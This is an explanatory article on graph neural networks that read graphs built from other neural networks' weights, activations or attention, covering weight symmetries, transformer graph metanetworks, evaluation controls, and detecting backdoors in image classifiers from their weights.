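# Graph neural networks and graph representations of what happens inside neural networks

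## Computation graphs and graph neural networks

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple operations. A computation graph represents this series as a directed graph. Its nodes stand for the operations or the values they produce, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second takes the first as input. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the details of the operations, so the graph comes with no explanation of what its parts do. Some researchers inspect these graphs by eye to find out. Others train a second model on them, often a graph neural network (GNN), which takes a graph as input. They use this model to infer how accurate the original network is, which of its parts produce a certain behaviour, or whether one of its answers is wrong.

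### A small network and its graph

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, then adds up the products and usually passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. Here is a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and a single output:

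- h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- y = 3·h1 − h2

For the input x = (2, 1), this gives h1 = 3, h2 = 3 and y = 6. As a graph, the network has five nodes (x1, x2, h1, h2, y) and six edges, one for each weight. For example, the edge from x2 to h1 has weight −1, and the edge from h1 to y has weight 3. Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) point out in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* that the same construction works for any feedforward network, one whose arrows never loop back.

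The weights are the same for every input, but the values at the neurons, called activations, change. For x = (1, 3), the total at the first hidden neuron is −1, so h1 = 0, while h2 = 4 and y = −4. The edge from h1 to y still has weight 3, but it contributes nothing to the output, compared with 9 for x = (2, 1). One could label that edge with its weight, which describes the network in general, or with its contribution, which describes the network on one input. Both labellings appear in the literature, and they support different conclusions.

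### Transformers in brief

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that suits graphs well. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. An attention head takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the residual stream at another. How much it takes from each token depends on attention scores, which the head computes anew for every text. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer resembles the small network above but is much larger, and it works on each token's vector separately. A final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

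Since all these components add to the same running total, a head in the second layer can directly affect an MLP in the twentieth. A graph of a transformer therefore needs edges between components many layers apart, and the number of these edges grows quickly.

Choosing the nodes is harder. An attention head or an MLP layer does many unrelated jobs across different texts, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suspect that neurons mix concepts partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons. They use features as nodes instead. A feature is a learned direction in the network's activations that is active on few inputs and can often be interpreted as a concept.

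### How a graph neural network computes

A GNN keeps a state for every node, in practice a vector, and updates all the states in rounds. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models, most of which looked rather different on paper, follow one scheme. Write s(v) for the state of node v and e(w, v) for whatever the edge from w to v carries. One round of message passing is then

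- message: m(v) = Σ M( s(v), s(w), e(w, v) ), summed over the neighbours w of v
- update: s′(v) = U( s(v), m(v) )

and after the last round a readout R turns the whole set of node states into one answer. Training fits M, U and R. Every node uses the same M and U, which is why one trained GNN can process graphs of different sizes.

The small network is enough to work through a round by hand. Suppose the graph holds only the weights, with no input, and let every node start with the state 1. Let a message be the edge's weight times the sender's state, and let the update add the summed messages to the node's own state. (A real GNN would learn its own functions; these keep the arithmetic short.)

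| Node | Incoming messages | State after one round |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | none | 1 |
| x2 | none | 1 |
| h1 | 2, −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| h2 | 1, 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| y | 3, −1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

If the readout sums the node states, the output for the whole graph is 10. After one round, the state of y depends only on the two edges that enter it. In a second round, y would receive the new states of h1 and h2, which depend on the weights of the edges from x1 and x2. After k rounds, a node's state depends on everything within k steps of it. In this example, messages travel only in the direction of the arrows, but Lim and colleagues often let them travel both ways.

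Another method of combining messages could replace the sum, as long as the order of the neighbours makes no difference. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that an average loses the number of neighbours, and a maximum loses all but the largest message. At h1, a maximum would keep the 2 and drop the −1.

A GNN can make predictions about a whole graph, its nodes or its edges. Lim and colleagues pool over the whole graph to predict a single number, the network's accuracy. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) uses tokens as nodes, so it can skip the pooling and score each token to find which ones belong to a false or unsupported passage. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) scores each edge of a transformer's computation graph to estimate which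 edges belong to a circuit, a small part of the graph said to produce one particular behaviour.

### Why the names of the nodes do not matter

Swapping h1 and h2 in the small network, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. But if we list the weights into the first hidden neuron, then the second, then the output, the swap changes the list from (2, −1, 1, 1, 3, −1) to (1, 1, 2, −1, −1, 3). A model that took such lists as input would have to learn that both describe the same network. This reordering is an example of a weight symmetry, which the next section covers.

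A GNN gives the same answer after the swap by construction. The node that used to be h1 has the same neighbours and edge weights as before, so it receives the same messages and reaches the same state, 2. The readout then adds 1, 1, 3, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the answer is still 10. This requires both the aggregation and the readout to ignore order, a condition Gilmer and colleagues place on the readout. A whole-graph answer that doesn't change under relabelling is called "permutation invariant". Predictions for single nodes or edges are "equivariant", meaning that relabelling the nodes reorders the predictions in the same way.

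A GNN that ignores node names can fail to distinguish networks that compute different functions. Swapping x1 and x2 in the small network's formula for h1 gives h1 = ReLU(2·x2 − x1). For the input (2, 1), the new network outputs −3 instead of 6, so it computes a different function. But its graph differs from the original only in the names of the nodes, so the GNN above would again return 10. The GNN can tell the two networks apart only if each input node carries a label identifying which input it is.

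### The kinds of graph

Researchers have built different kinds of graphs from trained networks. Lim and colleagues use the weights. Tan and colleagues use whole components as nodes and the pathways through the residual stream as edges. Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs from the features of a transcoder, which they train as a sparse replacement for the MLP layers. Frasca and colleagues connect tokens wherever an attention score exceeds a threshold. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from brain imaging. They record each neuron's activity as the model processes a text token by token, then connect pairs of neurons by the correlation between their records.

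| Graph | A node is | An edge is | Does it change with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Lim and colleagues) | a neuron | a trained weight | No |
| Components (Tan and colleagues) | an attention head or MLP layer | a possible pathway between two components | The wiring does not; the values measured on it do |
| Features (Ameisen and colleagues) | an active feature, an input token, an output logit, or an error node for what the transcoder fails to reproduce | the estimated direct effect of one node on a later one | Yes, one graph per prompt |
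| Tokens (Frasca and colleagues) | a token | attention from one token to an earlier one | Yes |
| Correlated neurons (Zheng and colleagues) | a neuron | the correlation between two neurons' activity | The correlations do; the set of neurons does not |

Unlike the other graphs, the correlation graph can have edges that don't follow any step of the computation. In the small network, no edge joins h1 and h2. But on the inputs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), h1 takes the values 2, 4, 6 and h2 takes the values 1, 2, 3. Their correlation is 1 because both depend on x1.

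### Scoring a predictor

Many results in this field are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two of the small network's six edges belong to a circuit, and a classifier gives them 0.9 and 0.6, while the other four get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive edge scores higher in seven of the eight positive-negative pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

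AUROC can be computed without choosing a cut-off between "yes" and "no", which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it is not affected by how rare the positives are. Frasca and colleagues' detector reaches an AUROC of 0.754 for hallucinated tokens in news summaries written by a language model. On the same data, its area under the precision–recall curve, which is low when many of the flagged tokens are false alarms, is only 0.227.

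### What the edges contribute

A model that scores well on a graph might have done just as well using only the nodes. The usual check is a no-graph control, which retrains the same predictor without the edges and compares the scores. In the worked example above, removing the edges leaves every node at 1 and the readout at 5, as it would for any other network with five nodes, so only the edges can distinguish these networks. Real graphs have richer node features, so the effect of removing their edges is hard to predict.

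The habit comes from poor results for GNNs elsewhere in graph learning. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2019) reported that on three standard sets of biochemical graphs, none of the GNNs tested beat a baseline that ignored the graph structure. But the baseline also had a different architecture, which might explain the result. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, avoided this problem by training the same GNN with and without edges. On a synthetic task with random edges, where the right answer depended only on the nodes, accuracy was 94.5% with edges and 97.5% without. The GNN could have ignored the edges by setting one group of weights to zero, but it did not learn to do so. The paper also proves that even unlimited training data does not guarantee that a GNN will learn to ignore irrelevant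 edges. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want every graph benchmark to report a well-tuned baseline that uses only the node features.

If the control does as well as the full model, the edges may still hold useful information that this particular GNN failed to exploit, or the control may never have lost that information. In *GraphPass*, Saglain (2026) trained GNNs on synthetic control-flow graphs, which show how a program can jump between blocks of code, and changed the edges while keeping the node features fixed. One type of GNN scored 92.2% with the true edges, 95.0% with none and 86.5% with random ones. Another, which weights each node's neighbours by attention, scored 93.1%, 87.0% and 89.5%. Removing the edges therefore helped the first GNN and hurt the second. But three of the eight node features, including the number of blocks that can follow a given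 block, were computed from the edges, so even the model without edges had some local information about the graph. The no-edge version of the first GNN also beat a plain network fed with averaged node features by almost ten points. Comparing a GNN only with that plain network would have made the edges seem responsible for a gain that came from processing each node separately.

When a full model beats its control, the meaning of the gap depends on what the control removed. Frasca and colleagues report that removing the edges from their graphs lowers performance from 0.754 to 0.708 on the news summaries and from 0.817 to 0.806 on arithmetic problems. Those edges carry the attention scores between different tokens, so the drop combines the loss of the scores with the loss of the connections. Tan and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.946 with message passing and 0.926 without. Their GNN treats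 each pathway of the transformer as a node of a second graph, and the control keeps all of these nodes and their features. It removes only the exchange of information between pathways that meet, so this gap comes from a cleaner comparison.

### Prediction and mechanism

Even if the edges clearly improve a predictor's accuracy, they may not describe how the network computes its output. Whether they do is a question throughout the work on these graphs. For example, the perfect correlation between h1 and h2 might be very useful for guessing what kind of input the network has received, although neither neuron affects the other.

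Matching the network's output is not enough either. Whenever both hidden neurons of the small network are active, the formulas simplify to y = 5·x1 − 4·x2. A graph with two edges, from x1 to y with weight 5 and from x2 to y with weight −4, therefore gives the right output for these inputs, such as 6 for x = (2, 1). But the graph contains no hidden neurons, and for x = (1, 3), where h1 is inactive, it gives −7 instead of −4. Ameisen and colleagues face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. For a given prompt, they correct their stand-in model so that its activations and outputs exactly match the original's, but they warn that this "does not guarantee" that the two models use the same mechanisms.

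One has to intervene on the network to see the difference. Ablating h1 (setting it to zero) while keeping the input at (2, 1) changes y from 6 to −3. The original six-edge graph predicts this change correctly, but the two-edge graph makes no prediction because it doesn't contain h1.

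## Turning a network's weights into a graph

The small network's six-edge graph, with trained weights on its edges and no input, is a weight graph. A GNN that takes a weight graph as input is called a graph metanetwork. Lim and colleagues developed the idea at about the same time as Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024), who presented it in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*.

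For a plain MLP, Kofinas and colleagues make one node per neuron and one edge per weight. The node's feature is the neuron's bias, a trained constant that most networks add to the weighted sum. Input nodes get 0, as do all five nodes of the small network, which has no biases. Lim and colleagues instead add one extra node per layer and put the biases on edges from it to the neurons. This lets the GNN update each bias in a single step using the other biases in its layer.

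Some layers use the same weight many times. In an example from Lim and colleagues, an image filter with four weights slides over a 32 × 32 grid and helps compute 1,024 values. A full computation graph would need an edge for every use of a weight, so it would grow with the image. Their "parameter graph" has only one edge per weight. Transformers apply the same matrices at every token, so their parameter graph is the same size for a short text and a long one.

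Each input and output node needs its own label, while hidden neurons in the same layer share one. When Kofinas and colleagues removed these labels, their GNN's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points on the task of recognising handwritten digits from the weights of small networks that store the images.

### Different weights, same function

The small network has many equivalent versions. Besides swapping h1 and h2, one can double the weights into h1 and halve the weight out of it:

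- original: h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y = 3·h1 − h2
- swapped: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2), y = −h1 + 3·h2
- rescaled: h1 = ReLU(4·x1 − 2·x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y = 1.5·h1 − h2

The last column of this table gives the readout of the hand-worked GNN from the previous section.

| Version | Weights as a list | y for (2, 1) | y for (1, 3) | GNN readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
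| Original | 2, −1, 1, 1, 3, −1 | 6 | −4 | 10 |
| Swapped | 1, 1, 2, −1, −1, 3 | 6 | −4 | 10 |
| Rescaled | 4, −2, 1, 1, 1.5, −1 | 6 | −4 | 9.5 |

A model that takes the list as input would have to learn many such equivalences. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each has (10!)² orderings, about 13 trillion, and each hidden ReLU neuron can also be rescaled by any positive factor. One could train the model on randomly reordered copies, but Kofinas and colleagues warn that this can take vastly more computation. The GNN handles every reordering by construction, but not the rescaling, as the 9.5 shows.

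### Adding the scaling symmetry

The rescaling works because ReLU(a·t) = a·ReLU(t) for any positive a. For tanh and sine, a can only be 1 or −1, so the only change allowed is to flip the signs of all weights into and out of a neuron. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) presents a GNN that respects these rescalings and sign flips as well as reorderings.

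Their design makes a node's state scale in step with its neuron. If neuron j grows by a factor q(j), its state must grow by q(j) too, and the state of the edge from j to i must change by q(i)/q(j), just as the weight does. The message multiplies the sender's state by the edge's state, so the sender's factor cancels:

q(j) · q(i)/q(j) = q(i)

Each message arrives with the factor that the receiving node should have. The update must preserve this factor, so it multiplies a linear function of the state by a quantity that does not depend on scale. Before the readout, the GNN removes the remaining factors. For positive scales, it divides each state vector by its length, keeping only its direction. For sign flips, it passes both x and −x through the same small network and adds the results.

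In the hand-worked GNN, starting the hidden nodes at 1 causes the problem, because that starting value does not double when h1 does. Suppose instead that the hidden and output nodes start at their bias, 0, and only the inputs start at 1. In the original network, h1 is 1 and h2 is 2 after one round, and y is 3·1 − 2 = 1 after two. In the rescaled network, h1 is 2 instead of 1, but y is still 1.5·2 − 2 = 1.

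Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also tried training ordinary metanetworks on randomly rescaled copies instead of building in the symmetry. For small sine networks that store pictures of clothing, where rescaling means flipping signs, this raised the accuracy of the GNN by Kofinas and colleagues from 68.0% to 72.0%, but the scale-equivariant GNN reached 80.5%. For ReLU networks, it made all three metanetworks tested worse at ranking image classifiers by accuracy. Positive scales have no upper limit, so random samples may miss much of the range. Building in the symmetry barely helped on this task, giving a rank correlation with the true order of 0.928, against 0.927 for the best metanetwork without it.

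The method covers MLPs and convolutional networks. It does not cover skip connections, normalisation layers or the softmax function that turns scores into proportions, all of which transformers use.

### The symmetries of a transformer

In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) work out a set of symmetries for a whole language model and build a graph that matches them. They call the method GMT.

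Let the residual stream have d coordinates. Each attention head has a query matrix W_q and a key matrix W_k, both of size d × d_k, where d_k is usually much smaller than d. For token vectors x(m) and x(n), written as rows, the attention score is

score(m, n) = x(m) · W_q · W_kᵀ · x(n)ᵀ / √d_k

The query and key matrices, W_q and W_k, affect attention only through their product W_q·W_kᵀ. Replacing W_q with W_q·G and W_k with W_k·(G⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible d_k × d_k matrix G, leaves this product unchanged because W_q·G·G⁻¹·W_kᵀ = W_q·W_kᵀ. This is called a general-linear symmetry because G can be any invertible matrix.

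For example, suppose one token's query vector is (1, 2) and another's key vector is (2, 1), so their dot product is 4. If we add the first coordinate of every query to its second, and subtract the second coordinate of every key from its first, the vectors become (1, 3) and (1, 1), and their dot product is still 4. Reordering or rescaling coordinates could not produce this change.

A head's value matrix W_v, which picks out what the head takes from a token, and its output matrix W_o, which writes the result into the residual stream, also enter only through their product, so each head allows a second, independent choice of invertible matrix. The order of the heads makes no difference because the layer adds up their outputs. Earlier work established these attention symmetries, and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists them. *Functional Equivalence in Attention*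 (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that if two single attention layers without position encoding compute the same function, then for almost all weights they differ only by these symmetries.

The rest of the model adds three kinds of reordering. The hidden neurons of each MLP layer can change places, as in the small network. The d coordinates of the residual stream can also change places, but only if every block uses the same new order, because all components read from and write to the same stream. The vocabulary can be renumbered, but only if the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits, change together.

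This last change does not strictly preserve the function, because the renumbered model gives the same answers only if one also renumbers the tokens in its input and output. GMT gives vocabulary nodes no individual labels, so it produces the same graph for a model and for a copy in which "cat" and "dog" have exchanged all their weights, even though the two would behave differently on ordinary text. Omitting the labels is reasonable when models have different vocabularies, but it discards information when they share one. Wolanowsky and colleagues note that an earlier graph by Boris Knyazev and colleagues labels the tokens in that case.

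### Coupling edges and head nodes

A graph of a transformer must allow all of these changes and no others. Ordinary weight edges allow too many. If every node of one layer connects to every node of the next, reordering either layer independently changes only the names of the nodes in the graph. This is correct for the hidden neurons of an MLP but wrong for the residual stream, because coordinate 5 after one block must line up with coordinate 5 after the next.

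GMT fixes this with coupling edges, which have no weight and join each node only to the node with the same index in another layer. The nodes in one layer therefore can't be reordered unless the nodes in the other are reordered the same way. Coupling edges link the successive copies of the residual stream, and also link the first layer of vocabulary nodes to the last.

In the main version of GMT, each attention head has its own set of d nodes, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. Edges carrying the entries of W_q·W_kᵀ lead into these nodes, and edges carrying the entries of W_v·W_o lead from them back to the residual stream. Coupling edges fix the order of the nodes within each head, but node 3 of one head could still be swapped alone with node 3 of another. This would mix parts of the two heads and generally change the function. GMT therefore adds one head node per head and connects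 it to all d nodes of that head, so that they can only be swapped as a group. Wolanowsky and colleagues take this idea from Knyazev and colleagues. The first graph metanetworks used one shared set of nodes for all heads, so they treated some non-equivalent models as equivalent.

| Change that GMT allows | Where one can choose freely | What handles it in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the hidden neurons of an MLP layer | in every block | ordinary weight edges |
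| Apply an invertible matrix to queries and keys, or to values and outputs | in every head, once for each pair | edges that carry the products |
| Reorder the heads | in every block | head nodes |
| Reorder the residual stream | once for the whole model | coupling edges between its copies |
| Renumber the vocabulary | once for the whole model | coupling edges from the first layer to the last |

### What the theorem guarantees

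Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one gives the other, with all labels and edge weights unchanged. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that two transformers of the same shape have isomorphic GMT graphs exactly when some combination of the changes in the table turns one set of weights into the other.

By the theorem, the two graphs are isomorphic exactly when such a combination exists. Any message-passing GNN then gives both models the same prediction without having to learn that they are equivalent. Because the graphs otherwise differ, the construction loses only the choice among equivalent weights. A particular GNN may still fail to tell two different graphs apart, since message passing cannot distinguish all graphs.

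The second direction requires the matrices W_q and W_k of every head to have rank d_k, the largest possible, and the value and output matrices to have full rank too. This is because the graph stores only products, and the proof has to recover the factors from them. Suppose two heads have the same product, A·Bᵀ = A′·B′ᵀ, and all four matrices have full rank. Then A′ = A·G with G = Bᵀ·B′·(B′ᵀ·B′)⁻¹, and G is invertible. If instead W_q were all zeros, the product would be zero for any W_k, so two heads could have the same product even if no invertible matrix related their W_k matrices. This exception matters little, because heads with equal products compute the same thing.

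### Two versions of GMT

The version described so far is GMT-GL, named after the general-linear symmetry. Its edges in the attention layers carry entries of products, so no edge there corresponds to a single weight. A second version, GMT-P, has one edge for each weight in the query, key, value and output matrices. It needs neither head nodes nor a rank condition, but the only changes inside a head that leave its graph the same are reorderings of the d_k coordinates. The earlier change from (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (1, 3) and (1, 1) gives a different GMT-P graph, so the GNN would have to learn that both graphs represent the same model.

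Which version suits a task depends partly on what is being predicted. If the prediction concerns only the function, the choice of G is noise. But training history can leave traces in the separate matrices that are lost in their product. Identifying which weights a later round of training changed requires a graph in which each weight has its own edge, and Wolanowsky and colleagues use only GMT-P for that task. The two versions performed almost equally at predicting the mix of texts in a model's training data, which suggests that handling the full general-linear symmetry added little there.

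### Symmetries that GMT misses or wrongly assumes

Wolanowsky and colleagues do not claim that GMT covers every symmetry. It ignores the scaling and sign symmetries of activation functions and a similar symmetry in the normalisation layers, which multiply each coordinate by a trained scale and add a trained shift. Doubling a coordinate's scale and shift and halving the weights that multiply it in the next matrix leaves the network's output unchanged.

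A larger omission concerns models that use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that only divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotating a vector does not change that size. *ARO* (2026) notes that if the normalisation has no trained scale, one can rotate the whole residual stream by any orthogonal matrix and adjust the weights so that the model's output stays the same. For example, a token vector (3, 4) could become (5, 0). GMT allows only reorderings of the coordinates, so it gives such equivalent models different graphs.

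Missing a symmetry gives the GNN more to learn, but assuming a false one is worse because it erases real differences between models. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use, can make an assumed symmetry false. RoPE rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the positions of their tokens. Tran and colleagues show that this puts a rotation between W_q and W_kᵀ, so G cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. For a head of width 128, this reduces the number of free parameters in G from 16,384 to 128. The value and output matrices keep their full symmetry.

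If we rotate each query in the earlier example a quarter turn clockwise before taking the dot product, the original query (1, 2) becomes (2, −1), and its product with the key (2, 1) is 3. The altered query (1, 3) becomes (3, −1), and its product with the key (1, 1) is 2. The two heads now compute different scores, but W_q·W_kᵀ is the same for both, so GMT-GL would give them the same graph. GMT-P has a related problem, since it treats a head's query and key coordinates as interchangeable, but RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates at its own speed. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove the theorem for a transformer without RoPE, so these problems don't contradict it, but their graphs would need changes to represent a RoPE model faithfully.

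Two other common designs need similar care. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses weight symmetries to store models at lower precision, points out that any change to the values must therefore be the same for all heads in a group. The MLP layers of Llama-style models multiply two projections of the input together, then map the result back with a third matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that one can scale a neuron's row in one of the two projections and undo this in the third matrix. GMT's MLP graph represents only two weight matrices, so it would need extra edges to represent such a layer.

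### A graph without an input

A weight graph shows which paths exist in a network, but not which of them the network uses on a given input. If h1 were inactive on every input the network received, as it is on (1, 3), its edge to y would still have weight 3 and look just as important.

Attention widens the gap because the graph contains the matrices from which a head computes its scores, but not the scores themselves. The graph therefore cannot show that a head copied a name from the third token to the tenth. GMT-GL also places the query-key product and the value-output product one after the other, as if signals flowed through both. In the model, the query-key product determines how much the head takes from each token, and the value-output product determines what it takes. Because each model has only one graph, the graph cannot help judge whether a particular answer is wrong.

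In principle, the weights determine the output for every input. Lim and colleagues prove that a graph metanetwork operating on a full computation graph can reproduce the forward pass of any feedforward network. The proof shows that suitable GNN parameters exist, but training may not find them. Kofinas and colleagues provide information about behaviour more directly, through what they call probe features. They run a few sample inputs through the network and store the resulting activations at the nodes. With (1, 3) as a probe, the five nodes of the small network would receive 1, 3, 0, 4 and −4, showing that h1 is inactive for this input. The samples are the same for every network, and training selects them to improve the prediction. They add some information about behaviour, but only on those inputs.

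### Size and memory

A graph with one edge per weight is as large as the language model it represents, and a GMT-GL graph can be much larger. For each head, GMT-GL replaces two matrices, which have 2·d·d_k entries in total, with their product, which has d² entries. In a model with a residual stream of width d = 4,096 and 32 heads of width d_k = 128, the query and key matrices of one head have about 1 million weights, but their product has 16.8 million entries. A whole attention layer grows from 67 million weights to 1.07 billion edges. The increase is smaller with fewer heads, and with a single head of full width, the product has fewer entries than the two matrices.

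The GNN also needs more memory per edge than the model needs per weight. Wolanowsky and colleagues use a state of 64 numbers for each edge. At four bytes per number, one set of edge states takes about 1.1 gigabytes for a model with 4.4 million weights, the average size in their larger collection. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would take 1.8 terabytes, not counting the intermediate values that training needs.

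Their models were small for this reason. One collection had 91,000 to 150,000 weights per model and the other 3.8 to 5.1 million. The models in both worked with single characters, so the vocabulary had at most 65 entries. Even so, they had to recompute intermediate values during training because storing them took too much space, even on graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. They also limited GMT-GL to 130 passes through the larger collection, compared with 400 for the other methods. They expect much larger models will need graph-learning methods designed for the purpose.

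One way to reduce the computation is to train the metanetwork on small networks and apply it to large ones. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that networks of different widths can compute the same function. Duplicating both hidden neurons of the small example network and halving all the outgoing weights leaves y unchanged, but raises the hand-worked GNN's readout from 10 to 15. Averaging the states within each layer gives 1, 2.5 and 3 for both networks. Ma and colleagues build such averages into the GNN and make a further change so that similar functions receive similar predictions. When the input networks were trained under a scheme that keeps training similar across widths, the metanetwork maintained its performance on networks up to 42 times as wide as those it was trained on. They tested MLPs and convolutional networks, varied the width but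 not the depth, and did not try transformers.

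## What graph networks infer from weights

Wolanowsky and colleagues used GMT to predict which texts a small language model was trained on, whether it was later fine-tuned, and which weights the fine-tuning changed. They trained all the models themselves, so they knew the right answers.

For the first task, they trained 3,000 models with about 121,000 weights each on Shakespeare, Wikipedia and TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Each model was trained on the same amount of text, but with random proportions of the three sources, which GMT had to predict. The score is the KL divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), where p is a source's true share and q is its predicted share, so a perfect prediction scores 0.

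The other two tasks used 4,000 models trained on Shakespeare, each with about 4.4 million weights. Half were then fine-tuned on Wikipedia with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix.

| Method | Training mix: KL divergence | Training mix: mean error per text | Fine-tuned or not: AUROC | Changed weights: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network on the list of weights | 0.264 | 0.195 | 0.624 | 0.431 |
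| DeepSets, which treats the weights as an unordered set | 0.268 | 0.197 | 0.578 | 0.431 |
| Earlier graph metanetworks | 0.170 | 0.144 | 0.936 | 0.904 |
| GMT-P | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| GMT-GL | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.956 | not applicable |

The two methods without a graph learned almost nothing about the training mix. Since all mixtures were equally likely, always answering "one third each" would give a KL divergence of about 0.265 and a mean error of 0.198. GMT's KL divergence was about a quarter lower than that of the earlier graph metanetworks. Its typical error is still 12 percentage points, so it might estimate a true share of 50% as 38% or 62%. It also needs many examples. With only 500 models, all of the same architecture, its KL divergence was 0.204.

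All the graph methods used the same GNN, so GMT's lead over the earlier ones must come from its graph. The earlier graph left out the embedding matrix, which could have explained the lead, so Wolanowsky and colleagues repeated the first task without the embedding and unembedding matrices. Every method got worse, but GMT stayed ahead.

GMT-GL correctly classified 86.1% of models as fine-tuned or not, compared with 83.7% for the earlier graphs. However, half of the models had no second round of training, so the GNN may have learned to recognise the traces of LoRA training on any text. A third group of models, fine-tuned with LoRA on more Shakespeare, would show whether it had.

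On the third task, GMT-P labeled 95.2% of weights correctly, compared with 90.4% for the earlier graphs, which halves the error rate. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, changed and unchanged, so a classifier can't do well by always choosing the more common one. The plain network's macro-F1 of 0.431 is exactly what it would get by labeling every weight unchanged.

### Networks of other sizes

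The models in the first collection had three or five transformer blocks and one, two or four attention heads per block, but the training and test models came from the same mix. Ma and colleagues set a harder test by training metanetworks on narrow networks and evaluating them on wider ones. The two tasks were recognising the picture that a small network stores and predicting the accuracy of an image classifier.

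The first change makes the GNN ignore duplicated neurons. The GNN averages the node states within each layer and the messages that reach each node, and it multiplies every weight by the number of neurons in the layer the weight comes from. In the small example network, h1 is in a layer of two neurons, so its weight of 3 to y becomes 3·2 = 6. After duplication, the layer has four neurons and each copy of h1 has a weight of 1.5, which becomes 1.5·4 = 6.

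But the copies can also split the weight unequally. If their weights to y are 2.5 and 0.5, y stays the same, while the scaled weights become 10 and 2. A GNN that squared each weight would average 52 for these two copies, but 36 for equal ones. The second change prevents this difference by having the GNN use weights only to multiply the sender's state, as the network itself does. The average is then 6 in both cases.

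The restriction also helps with noise, because thousands of tiny random changes to the weights mostly cancel out in a neuron's total, while their squares would add up. It might limit what the GNN can learn, though Ma and colleagues saw no loss of performance in their experiments.

Both changes helped on every task, but with PyTorch's default settings, the GNN's performance still dropped as the networks got wider, because those settings let the weights of narrow and wide networks diverge. Performance stayed almost constant only when the GNN had both changes and the networks followed the maximal-update parameterization (μP), which keeps training similar across widths by adjusting the initial weights and learning rates.

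The theoretical guarantee covers only MLPs trained with the same optimiser and data as the narrow ones, with settings scaled by μP. Someone checking a downloaded model can't choose whether its developer met those conditions.

### Detecting backdoors with a graph

A backdoor, or trojan, makes a network misbehave only when its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. For example, a classifier might recognise every traffic sign correctly unless the sign has a certain sticker on it. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so a method that could detect the backdoor from the weights alone would be useful.

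*DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) turns the last layer of an image classifier into a graph. The nodes are the neurons that feed this layer and the output classes, and each weight is an edge between a neuron and a class. Each node carries a summary of the weights attached to it, which can include their mean, minimum, maximum, sum and a five-bin histogram. A GNN runs three rounds of message passing, averages the node states and labels the image classifier as clean or backdoored. Some variants add a second graph for the first convolutional layer.

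The best variants reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on networks trained for the study on handwritten digits and small photographs, with a 4 × 4 pixel patch as the trigger. The study also used 752 networks from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. The best variant reached 85.4% on the 151 test networks from this set, compared with 55% for always answering "backdoored". The 85.4% is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the highest of 15 variants' scores on those test networks. The lowest was 70.6%.

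*DeBUGCN* includes no control without the graph, but its comparison of node features gives some idea of where the useful information is. On the TrojAI networks of the ResNet type, the GNN scored 59.5% when the node summaries contained just the mean, minimum and maximum, which is below the 63% it would have scored by always answering "backdoored". Adding histograms raised the score to 87.6%, even though the edges and their weights stayed the same. In principle, the GNN could have worked out much of the histogram information from the edges, but it evidently did not. On the full set, which mixes two architectures, the histograms mattered less. A variant without them scored 83.4%, and those with them scored 80% to 82%.

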